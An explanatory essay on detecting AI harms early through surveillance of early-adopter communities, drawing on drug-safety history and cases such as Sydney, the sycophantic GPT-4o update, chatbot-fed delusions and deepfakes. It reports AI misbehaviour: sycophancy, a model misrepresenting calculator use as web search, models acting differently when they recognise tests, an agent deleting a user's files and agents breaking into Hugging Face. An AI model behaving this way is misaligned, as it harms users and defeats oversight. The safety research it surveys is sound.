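# Detecting emerging AI harms early from niche and early-adopter use

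## What early detection means and why testing before release is not enough

Early detection of AI harms means noticing that an AI system is hurting people while only a few early or heavy users have encountered the problem, before officials, companies or the press recognise it. In November 2022, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft was testing in the country, had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Similar behaviour became front-page news in February 2023, after Microsoft built Sydney's successor into its Bing search engine (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*).

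This harm was mild, and Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. The case is useful because much of the sequence is public. Another forum user wanted the bot fixed or removed. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that the support agent seemed not to know what the posts were about. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive, later wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

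### The basic vocabulary

Public health and drug safety have terms for what went wrong here, and most of them apply to AI. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's use or malfunction harmed someone or nearly did. A *signal* is a pattern in reports that suggests a new or growing harm and justifies investigation, without proving it. Two similar complaints on a forum might barely have qualified. *Exposure* is the number of people, conversations, miles or uses in which the harm could have occurred, and the number of incidents divided by exposure is the *rate*. Nobody outside Microsoft could have calculated a rate for Sydney, because the company did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India. Two complaints from two hundred testers would be alarming, but the same number from two million might mean very little, or might mean that hardly anyone bothers to complain.

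*Lead time* is the time between the first detectable sign of a harm and its general recognition. For Sydney, it was about twelve weeks, counting from the November post. It could have been longer, because Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020.

Detecting harms earlier means more false alarms. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that turn out to be real, and it falls quickly when real harms are rare, even for a method that seems good. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 clusters of complaints in a year, and 10 of them reflect a real new harm. Its method catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms are real, a positive predictive value of about 15%. A team willing to act on two forum posts would have gained twelve weeks of warning about Sydney, but it would also have spent much of the year investigating pranks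 and one-off glitches.

Epidemiologists call the continuous collection and reading of such data surveillance, and they distinguish four kinds of it:

- **Passive** surveillance means waiting for reports. Microsoft's forum worked this way, and so does much of drug safety, which relies on *spontaneous reports*, the ones that people choose to send without being asked or obliged. It is cheap and in principle open to everybody, but many people never report, a limitation that *Pharmacovigilance*, a review of the field, stresses.
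- **Active** surveillance means going to look, for instance by interviewing a sample of users or reading a random sample of conversations whether or not anyone complained.
- **Sentinel** surveillance means watching a few chosen sites closely because a harm is likely to show there early. Influenza monitoring uses selected clinics; the AI equivalent might be a handful of schools, or a forum of very heavy users.
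- **Syndromic** surveillance means watching indirect signs that move before anyone has confirmed a case, such as pharmacy sales of fever remedies, or a sudden rise in searches for how to delete a chatbot's memory.

Existing public databases of AI incidents collect reports passively, mostly from the news, so a journalist usually has to hear of a harm before a database includes it.

### What testing can and cannot rule out

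Early detection is needed because testing before release can miss serious harms, especially rare ones. Suppose a harm affects each user independently with probability *p*. The chance that none of *n* testers experiences it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small. This is the *rule of three* in statistics, which says that if no case appears among *n* people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, gives the rule for samples larger than 30.

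If none of 3,000 testers is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Among 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people. The true number could be anywhere from zero to that, and a test of this size can't narrow it further. Lowering the upper limit to 100 people would take three million testers, none of them harmed. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) points out that studies of medicines during development generally stop at about 3,000 people.

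The rule also overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that the testers resemble later users and that somebody would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. A harm that takes months of heavy use to develop, as chatbot-related delusions may, will not show up in a two-week trial of any size.

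A drug trial needs people, but a developer can test a language model with millions of automated queries. In practice, test sets have been much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that they contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Testers also tend to take one answer per question, although a model's answers vary from one try to the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries per request. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query, a system that receives a million queries a day will produce it about once a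 day.

Both groups propose ways to learn more from a small test. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and reweight the results to recover the original model's probability. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a bad answer to each test question, fit a line through the ten riskiest questions and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. But both methods require someone to have already named the harm and built a way to recognise it, and the forecasts also assume that later users will ask the same sorts of questions as the testers did.

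The most realistic pre-release test with published results partly addresses that objection. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes the old model's last reply, has the unreleased model write a new one, and grades the result. Across releases, the typical forecast of how often a known misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in every billion messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of one million.

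Spotting a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than counting a familiar one. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues audited about 700,000 items of real traffic after the release of GPT-5.4. By the rule of three, finding no cases in a sample that size would rule out any behaviour more common than about 1 in 233,000. The researchers claimed only 1 in 35,000, because they assumed that their audit would reliably pick up a new behaviour only once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new behaviours at once. The weaker claim is better suited to unknown harms, but it still assumes that the audit misses nothing that appears ten times. Forecasts of known behaviours can also be badly wrong. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, was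 21 times more common in GPT-5.4 than forecast, mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one.

Another weakness of ordinary tests is that a language model can often identify a test, and may behave differently when it does. This problem has no real counterpart in medicine, because a drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as in ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99 to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use. The rate for replayed conversations was about the same as for real use, which is a strong argument for testing with them.

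Testers can also miss harms that are common. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated test results looked good and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A larger test group might not have helped, because users' approval was part of the problem.

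Testers in India had posted about Sydney's behaviour before its outbursts in February. After the outbursts, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true of labs, but the earlier posts make it harder to defend in Sydney's case.

### Thalidomide and the origins of drug monitoring

Medicine learned the same lesson from thalidomide, a sedative also used to treat morning sickness. It went on sale in Germany in 1956 and spread to more than 50 countries. By 1959 German doctors were seeing babies with phocomelia, a rare malformation of the limbs, but no one published the link to the drug until 1961, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, which puts the number of affected infants at about 12,000. The United States avoided this because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had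 withheld approval for lack of safety data.

In 1961, the Australian obstetrician William McBride warned about thalidomide in a letter to *The Lancet*. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* recounts that he had noticed malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally. One doctor could see this because the effect was enormous and because an obstetrician attends enough births, with and without the drug, to compare the rates.

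Governments then tried to make such letters routine. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, dating from the mid-1960s, asked doctors and dentists to report any unexpected reaction, and a black triangle on the label now marks medicines under additional monitoring, as *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* describes. In 1968 the World Health Organization started an international programme to pool national reports, which grew from 10 member countries to 165 by 2019, according to *WHODrug*. The field is called pharmacovigilance.

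In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed *algorithmovigilance*, which would monitor healthcare algorithms much as drugs are monitored. In 2024 Balendran and colleagues examined what each drug-monitoring practice would require for AI: evaluation after approval, case reports open to patients as well as staff, a shared vocabulary, methods for judging cause, and published lists of known adverse effects. Looking beyond medicine, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) proposed in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments link incident reports to data on who uses which system for what. Two reports from June 2025, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Stanford HAI, 2025) and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended reporting systems on the ground that no amount of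 care before release prevents every harm.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The comparison between drugs and AI holds on the points that matter most to the case for monitoring. In both fields, trials are too small and their participants too unlike the eventual users, so reports after release give the first hint of what the trials missed. Balendran and colleagues add that doctors widely prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, so the opacity of AI models is less new than it seems. Problems arise when someone tries to copy drug monitoring systems for AI.

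A drug keeps its formula, and a report of harm can give the batch number, but an AI model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and did not proactively announce the sycophantic one, so a complaint about "GPT-4o" could refer to any of several versions. However, OpenAI restored the earlier version within about a day, faster than a drug could be recalled from people's homes.

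Dose is harder to measure. Pharmacologists can ask whether doubling the milligrams of a drug doubles the harm, but there is no agreed unit of exposure to a chatbot. It could be messages, hours, months of use or the amount of information the system has stored about the user. Sometimes there is an obvious rough measure, as when Microsoft blamed very long sessions for some of Bing's behaviour and capped the number of exchanges. But if a model gives dangerous medical advice, a single message may be enough to cause harm, and counting messages would be almost useless to an investigator.

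A medicine also comes with a short list of approved uses, which tells investigators roughly who takes it and what would have happened to them without it. One language model may serve as a tutor, programmer, companion and legal adviser, and the mix of uses changes over time. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The average rate of harm across all uses can look reassuring even when one use is causing serious harm.

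Some users intend the harm they cause. People also abuse medicines, but drug monitoring is mostly designed for patients who want to get better and have every reason to report problems. A fraudster who uses a model to write scam messages will not file a report, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Passive surveillance is close to useless for intentional harms unless the victims or the company's own monitors can supply evidence.

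The most important difference for early detection may be that chatbot use has no equivalent of the doctor. The Yellow Card scheme relied on trained people who each saw many patients and knew what was normal. A chatbot user sees only their own conversations and has no baseline to compare them with. In the Sydney case, the person closest to McBride's role was a support agent, who asked whether the post was "regarding a Bing issue".

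AI companies have a written record of much of what passes between product and user, which no drug maker ever had. This record allowed Williams and colleagues to audit real traffic, although they left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. Outsiders have much less data. When the same researchers repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to be useful.

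## Whether AI harms appear first in small groups of users

Sydney alarmed a few testers in India before it alarmed anyone else, and some researchers think this order is typical. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes online communities as places that "often function as early-warning sensors", recording failures and distress well before developers or regulators acknowledge them. If that is right, someone with a small budget can look for early signs of harm in a few dozen forums instead of monitoring a billion users, though they would mostly collect noise if it is wrong.

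A testable version of the idea is that most AI harms that eventually became widely recognized were once much more common in some small group than elsewhere, that outsiders could see them there, and that those outsiders could have picked the group without hindsight. Each part can fail on its own. Members of the group may hide the harm, or enjoy it. A harm may be equally common everywhere and only look concentrated on Reddit because people there write about it. Even if the claim holds for every harm that later became well known, it doesn't show how many small-group alarms were not followed by wider harm, which is what anyone running a monitoring system most needs to know.

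### Why early users might meet harms first

Two older theories about how new products spread give the claim some support. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by when they adopt something new. He called the first 2.5% innovators and the next 13.5% early adopters, with cut-offs at two and one standard deviations before the average adoption date. In 1986 the economist Eric von Hippel described *lead users*, who have a need months or years before most of the market and would gain so much from meeting it that they often build or modify products themselves.

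Von Hippel's idea is probably more useful for AI than Rogers's. If a chatbot ends up with a billion users, Rogers's innovators would number 25 million, too many to watch closely. Lead users are fewer, and they put systems to new purposes. The people who first swapped strangers' faces into pornography were lead users, and so are people who give an AI agent full access to their computer.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026. Posts about runaway agents and related security problems rose steeply in early 2026, as tools such as OpenClaw, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, came into use. One user returned to the computer to find that an agent had deleted the entire home directory. Most people could not have had this happen to them, because they had never given an AI permission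 to delete anything.

Heavy users also have more exposure to AI. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) describes the case of Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation and ended up talking to it for up to 16 hours a day. Someone who chats for ten minutes a day would take more than three months to reach 16 hours.

Cases are also easier to notice in small groups. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 1,000 members of a forum of 10,000 heavy users, and 1 in a million of 100 million ordinary users. The forum has 10 cases, compared with 100 among ordinary users. But the 10 forum members can read each other's posts, and a moderator might see all of their cases in a week. The other 100 cases are seen one at a time by relatives, doctors and support staff who have never seen another.

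There are also reasons to expect some harms to appear later, in the wider population. Rogers found that early adopters tend to be richer and better educated than later adopters, so a harm that depends on poverty or inexperience could show up late. Skilled users may easily recover from a failure that would cause serious trouble for someone else. AI also harms people who never use it, including most of those whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes. Other harms need scale. For example, AI-written job applications might overwhelm employers if millions of people send them, but not if only a few do.

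### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes fit the claim best, at least in where they began. In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) examined r/deepfakes, the Reddit forum where people first gathered to swap faces into videos. The forum quickly became known for pornography made without its subjects' consent. The researchers knew of no other deepfake forum in serious use at the time. Their archive contains about 1,500 accounts and covers 14 December 2017 to 7 February 2018, when Reddit banned the forum.

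About a week after the ban, a privately owned site called MrDeepFakes opened. From the start of 2020 to August 2021 its forum averaged about 725 posts a month, less than a tenth of the level r/deepfakes had reached in January 2018. In its marketplace, 98.5% of the demand was for nonconsensual pornography. So the group that remained after the ban was smaller and less public, but newcomers could still find it. More than half of the 30 YouTube deepfake tutorials the researchers sampled linked to software whose download pages directed people to MrDeepFakes for help.

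Over the following years, making a sexual deepfake took less skill. In June 2019 someone released DeepNude, an app for turning a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its creator withdrew it within days, but imitators followed, now known as "nudify" apps. The same function later reached large platforms. Some of the Reddit users in Rowe and colleagues' collection said they were targeted after a widely used AI tool added a feature that let people undress someone in a photo and post the result publicly. The victims also changed. Members of MrDeepFakes mostly shared face data for actors, musicians and other celebrities, but a tool that needs only one photo can be used on people who aren't famous, such as a classmate.

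The amount of warning depends on the endpoint used to measure it. Journalists and lawmakers noticed r/deepfakes within its first weeks, so it gave very little warning before general recognition. But deepfakes took about five years to become common in news-based records, so anyone who took the forum seriously in January 2018 had years to prepare. Plenty of people already knew about deepfakes in those years, and the problem was getting someone to act.

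The longest series of counts comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 296 deepfake incidents in the database between March 2017 and September 2025. These include fraud and political fakes as well as sexual ones, so the series shows only roughly when any one kind spread.

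Abraham and colleagues wanted to separate a real rise in risk from growth in the number of tools and in press attention. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used GitHub stars as a stand-in for exposure. A star is a bookmark that a user of GitHub, a site for sharing software, gives to a project. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. Then they fitted a model that predicts monthly incidents from that total, the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" and a curved time trend. Their measure of risk is what the model leaves over, the logarithm of the observed count minus the logarithm of the predicted one. One version of the analysis divides the series like this:

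| Period | Incidents per month | Adjusted risk, in standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 to September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February to September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

The count was highest in the last period, but the adjusted risk had returned to near average because the tools had collected so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether each tool was doing less damage or the stars had grown faster than what they were meant to measure.

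Their preferred version has fewer divisions and puts the decisive break in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. They say the break coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both tools came out too late to explain it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Roop's repository as created on 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's on 17 August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the break. Both dates also fall after the jump that the table shows in January 2023.

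The date of the break is uncertain. Other reasonable settings move it anywhere from September 2021 to January 2023, and the database has only about ten deepfake incidents from October 2021 to December 2022. The rise itself is well supported, since it appears under every setting the researchers considered plausible. But a claim that the adjusted series gave a year's warning would rest on a few news stories and a count of bookmarks.

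The number at the top of the table matters more for early detection. An average of 0.2 incidents a month over 40 months is about eight incidents, in a period that covers the whole life of r/deepfakes. By Timmerman and colleagues' figures, that forum had well over 7,000 posts and comments in its busiest month. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the press seldom covered early misuse in such places, so the database under-records it. Someone reading Reddit would have seen the harm immediately in what members showed off to each other and asked for help with. They would not have seen complaints, because the members were the people doing the harm.

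### Chatbot-related delusions

In August 2023, before any case was known, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial warning that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He illustrated it with invented examples, such as a user convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he traces the warning to a "gut feeling" he had after trying ChatGPT. The warning was a good forecast, but it was not a signal because it wasn't based on any reports.

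The reports came in 2025, roughly in this order:

- In January, Reddit users began posting in small numbers about AI "personas" that they believed they had awakened. The posts surged at the start of April, according to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essayist recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were somewhere between 2,000 and tens of thousands, most of them short of psychosis.
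- In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported this in November, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, an investigation for the New York Times. Also in March, a mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had had a "delusional breakdown", a case mentioned in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.
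- Around the end of April, a Reddit thread about "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" led to a Rolling Stone article, which Slashdot's *After Reddit Thread on 'ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis', OpenAI Rolls Back GPT4o Update* summarises.
- Within weeks, moderators of r/accelerate, a forum for AI enthusiasts, announced that they had been quietly banning users who believed they had made an incredible discovery or had created or become a god. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* gives their count as "over 100".
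- In July, Østergaard submitted a second editorial, and the journal accepted it in two days. The first detailed case reports from clinicians followed late in the year, including one by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*.
- In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, according to PolitiFact.

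The March emails came six to eight weeks before press coverage and about four months before the second editorial. Counting from January adds two months to the lead time. Counting from Østergaard's first editorial gives a lead time of more than 20 months, but this is less impressive because other editorials have warned of harms that never happened.

Most of the earliest signs were not public. OpenAI had the emails, and a federal agency had the mother's complaint among many others. The Reddit posts were public, but their authors were celebrating. As with deepfakes, a search for people reporting harm would have missed most of them.

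It is less clear whether the people affected were a small group. By then hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, and *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes cases among grandmothers, teenage boys, homeless addicts and successful software developers. No list of likely communities drawn up in 2024 would have covered them. Many of them seem to have used the product in a similar way. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Among the reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, though it accounted for only a fifth of the reports. These people were established users of a mass-market product, and Rogers's categories barely apply to them.

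Most of the reports that gave a starting date put it between April and September 2025. That matches the Reddit surge, but the survey's timing makes the match weaker evidence. The survey opened on 7 August 2025, after months of press coverage, when people with a recent crisis had a name for it and somewhere to report it. Østergaard's evidence has a similar weakness, because news coverage was also rising sharply when monthly views of the 2023 editorial went from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025.

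The r/accelerate moderators came closer than anyone to the position of McBride, the obstetrician who raised the alarm about thalidomide. They saw many users and knew roughly what was normal on an AI forum. An enthusiasts' forum also had no obvious motive to exaggerate a problem with AI. But the story was already in the press by the time they spoke up, so their announcement gave an idea of the problem's scale but no early warning. Banning users also removed the evidence from the forum. If the moderators had posted a monthly count of such bans from January onwards, it might have been the best early data series anyone had.

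The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 25 April, a popular explanation for the wave, can't have started it, because the emails reached Altman in March and the Reddit surge began in early April. The update may have made the wave worse, though, and Østergaard points to it as a turning point, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. The LessWrong essayist suspects an earlier update, from 27 March. The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the April version. In August 2026, *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversations from 18 users who had been through delusional spirals, and found no steady improvement from one generation of models to the next.

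### Companion apps

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, had smaller and more devoted groups of users than ChatGPT, and some had problems years earlier. By January 2023, users of one such app, Replika, were complaining in app-store reviews that it made sexual advances they had not asked for. In February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing press reports and tests that showed risks to children. Official action followed the complaints quickly, though again through the work of journalists.

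Replika's response exposed a second harm. When the company removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023, many users mourned on Reddit as if a partner had died or had changed into someone else. Most people probably saw this as a quirk of one small forum. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a few days, and a much larger group of people reacted similarly. Rowe and colleagues found enough such posts in their Reddit collection to make grief over discontinued companions its own category, with spikes at particular moments. The expert-made list of AI risks they used for comparison has no such category. If February 2023 counts as the first sign and August 2025 as general recognition, the lead time was about 30 months, the longest of any case here that started from actual reports.

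Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, is a weaker example of a harm appearing first in a small group of users. Some users had described themselves on Reddit as addicted to it, but the wider public learned of the danger from a lawsuit. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of its characters, and his mother sued in October. A year later the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. It is hard to tell how much warning the earlier posts gave, because people often use the word "addicted" loosely.

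Whether a group like this is detected also depends on who is asked. Character.AI appears in 13 of the 95 first-hand reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, but in only 2 of the 90 from relatives, partners and friends. The first-hand group included 12 people under 18, and the other group included one. A system that relied on families would have received far fewer reports about this app than one that relied on users.

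### Harms that skipped the small group

Many users saw the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update at once, according to an opinion piece in Psychiatric Times (2025). It did not appear first in a small group outside the company, so even perfect monitoring of the right forums would have detected it only a day or two earlier.

A small group did notice first, but its members worked at OpenAI, where no outsider could have watched them. *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, Slashdot's summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model. Managers overruled the team after A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare what they do, showed that people kept coming back to the new one.

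The same update may have caused two harms that surfaced in different ways. Everyone could see the flattery, but its worst consequences probably fell on a much smaller number of people who talked to the model for hours a day. Withdrawing the update did not identify those people, and the consequences for them took months to come to light. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

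Some harms appear before an AI system has any users. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone monitoring hobbyist forums would have seen no warning signs.

In these cases, the claim seems to hold best for harms that depend on unusual use: very long conversations, emotional attachment, broad permissions, or a purpose the developer never intended. It holds poorly when a developer changes a product for everyone at once, or when the dangerous system is still inside the company. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on a handful of cases, all of which became famous.

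### The hindsight problem

Each of these timelines starts from a harm that became well known and works back to its first trace. At best, this shows what share of well-known harms had early traces in small groups. Anyone deciding whether to act on a forum thread needs to know what share of early traces turn into serious harms, and nobody has counted the ones that came to nothing. Suppose ten AI harms gained wide recognition over a few years and eight of them had appeared first in a small group. If small groups had raised 400 alarms of the same apparent quality over those years, 98% of the alarms would have been false, and investigating them all would have taken up nearly all of a team's time.

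Searching for early signs in hindsight also makes lead times look longer. When *The Rise of Parasitic AI* dated the persona posts to early 2025, commenters suggested earlier examples. One named Sydney and Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had come to believe that a Google chatbot was sentient. Another pointed to a meme image from 30 November 2022 that described AI personas spreading themselves through text that users post online. These may be real precursors, but once people know what to look for, a large enough archive will nearly always contain an earlier hint. Counting from that hint lengthens the lead time from weeks to years, even though no one was warned.

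The same bias can get into large datasets before anyone analyses them. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 Reddit forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then collected posts from those forums going back to January 2025. This suited their aim of finding a lot of relevant material. But it made the list less likely to include false alarms, meaning forums that were full of alarm in early 2025 and had calmed down by 2026. A forum like r/deepfakes, which Reddit shut after about two months, might not appear at all. The researchers also discussed three trends in depth, chosen to illustrate different kinds of growth, but did not do the same for complaints that faded.

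Their collection contains many warnings whose outcomes are still unknown. One user said a smart-home device had started commenting on the emotions in their voice. Another saw an AI tool produce passwords and internal addresses that seemed to come from a different customer. Others had opted out of letting a company train on their data and complained that the setting kept resetting after updates. Any of these could be the start of a large problem, a misunderstanding, or a short-lived bug.

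### A fair test

To test this fairly, researchers would record warnings first and check later which ones mattered. Nobody appears to have done this for AI harms, although the design is fairly simple.

The test starts with an entry rule that leaves little room for judgement. For example, an alarm goes on the list if at least five accounts in one community describe the same harm within 60 days, and neither a national news outlet nor the AI Incident Database has covered it. Applying the rule consistently matters more than the exact numbers. The team includes every complaint that meets the rule, even those that look silly, because leaving them out would involve the judgement that the test is meant to measure. The team then gives a dated copy of the list to someone who can't change it.

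The forum alarms also need a baseline. If 10% of them grow into recognised harms, that means little when 10% of ordinary complaints do the same. So the team would build a second list with the same rule from a random sample of general users, and a third from problems that developers disclose in their own test reports. If harms do appear first in small groups, forum alarms should come true more often than the others, or earlier, or both.

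The outcomes also need definitions in advance. Growth could mean that the harm's share of all AI-related posts, outside the community where it started, at least triples within a year. The measure has to be a share because Rowe and colleagues found that posts about AI harm increased throughout the 18 months they studied, so almost any raw count would go up. Recognition could mean the first acknowledgement by the company, a regulator or one of a fixed set of news outlets. The people who judge these outcomes should not know which list an alarm came from.

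Lead time is then the time from the day the alarm entered the list to the day of recognition. Older posts found later don't count, because nobody was acting on them. An alarm that shows no growth and no recognition after two years is a false alarm. At the end, the team also lists the harms that gained recognition during those two years and counts how many were on none of its earlier lists. The GPT-4o flattery would have counted as a miss for the forums.

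Two problems have no complete solution. First, the team will have to tell the company about some alarms because keeping them sealed would be too dangerous. If the company then fixes the problem, a correct alarm will look false. The best available response is to report those cases separately and show the results with and without them. Second, if the list leaks, a journalist may write about an item because it is on the list, and that coverage alone would make the forecast come true.

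The list of alarms also has to be long. If 10 of 100 alarms turn out to be real, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 5% to 18%, which is narrow enough to plan staffing. If 2 of 20 are real, it runs from about 1% to 32%, which is too wide to be much use. Even with 100 alarms, the average lead time would come from only ten cases, and one outlier like the 30 months for companion grief could double it.

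A quicker version could use old posts. Researchers could repeat Rowe and colleagues' work using only material from January to June 2025, even for choosing the forums and defining the categories of harm, then freeze the resulting list of alarms and follow each one to June 2026. The rise in complaints about agents in early 2026 would be a good test of whether the method detects a problem before it grows. The method for building the categories would need to change. Rowe and colleagues ranked about 43,000 concepts by how many posts mentioned them and kept the top 20,000. This suits a survey of common harms but may discard a new one while it is still confined to a few people.

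Hindsight could bias the archive version. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to sort the posts, and a model trained after mid-2025 may already contain information about which of these harms became important, which could lead it to favour them. Using an older model would help, and so would having people who had not followed the news check a sample, though such people may be hard to find. Deleted posts are a harder problem, since users who recover from a delusion, or regret sharing one, have good reason to remove what they wrote. A list that starts today avoids both problems, but it will take two years to produce an answer.

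## Choosing which groups and deployments to watch

A team that starts such a list today has to pick communities now, on a limited budget, because it can't wait two years to learn which ones give the best warnings. Public health has long experience with the same problem.

When Indonesia set up a network to monitor severe respiratory infections in 2013, it had enough money for only six sites among its 2,165 hospitals. *Application of WHO's guideline for the selection of sentinel sites* (Susilarini, Sitorus and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers chose them. They began with 50 public hospitals that had taken part in earlier monitoring, dropped those with poor reporting records, and kept at most two in each region. Teams then visited the remaining eight with a checklist covering everything from refrigerators to internet access. The researchers excluded two hospitals solely because their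 managers were reluctant to take part; they thought they could solve most other problems if a hospital was willing. Each site cost about $40,000 a year.

In its guideline, the World Health Organization advises countries to choose sites that are stable, feasible and representative, starting with one or a few and expanding only if those work well. A second hospital in a similar neighbouring province would have added more cases but little new information.

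An influenza network mainly follows trends in a known disease, so its sites should be representative of the country. Someone looking for an unknown harm instead wants a group unusual enough that the harm appears there first. Willingness to cooperate matters in both cases, so a small forum whose moderators answer questions may be more useful than a large one whose moderators don't.

### AIDS and the pentamidine requests

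The first published report of AIDS concerned a very unrepresentative group. *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (US Centers for Disease Control, 1981) describes five young gay men treated for a lung infection at three Los Angeles hospitals. In the United States, this infection almost never occurred in people without severely weakened immune systems, and these men had no apparent reason to have one. They did not know each other. Five cases justified a warning because almost none were expected.

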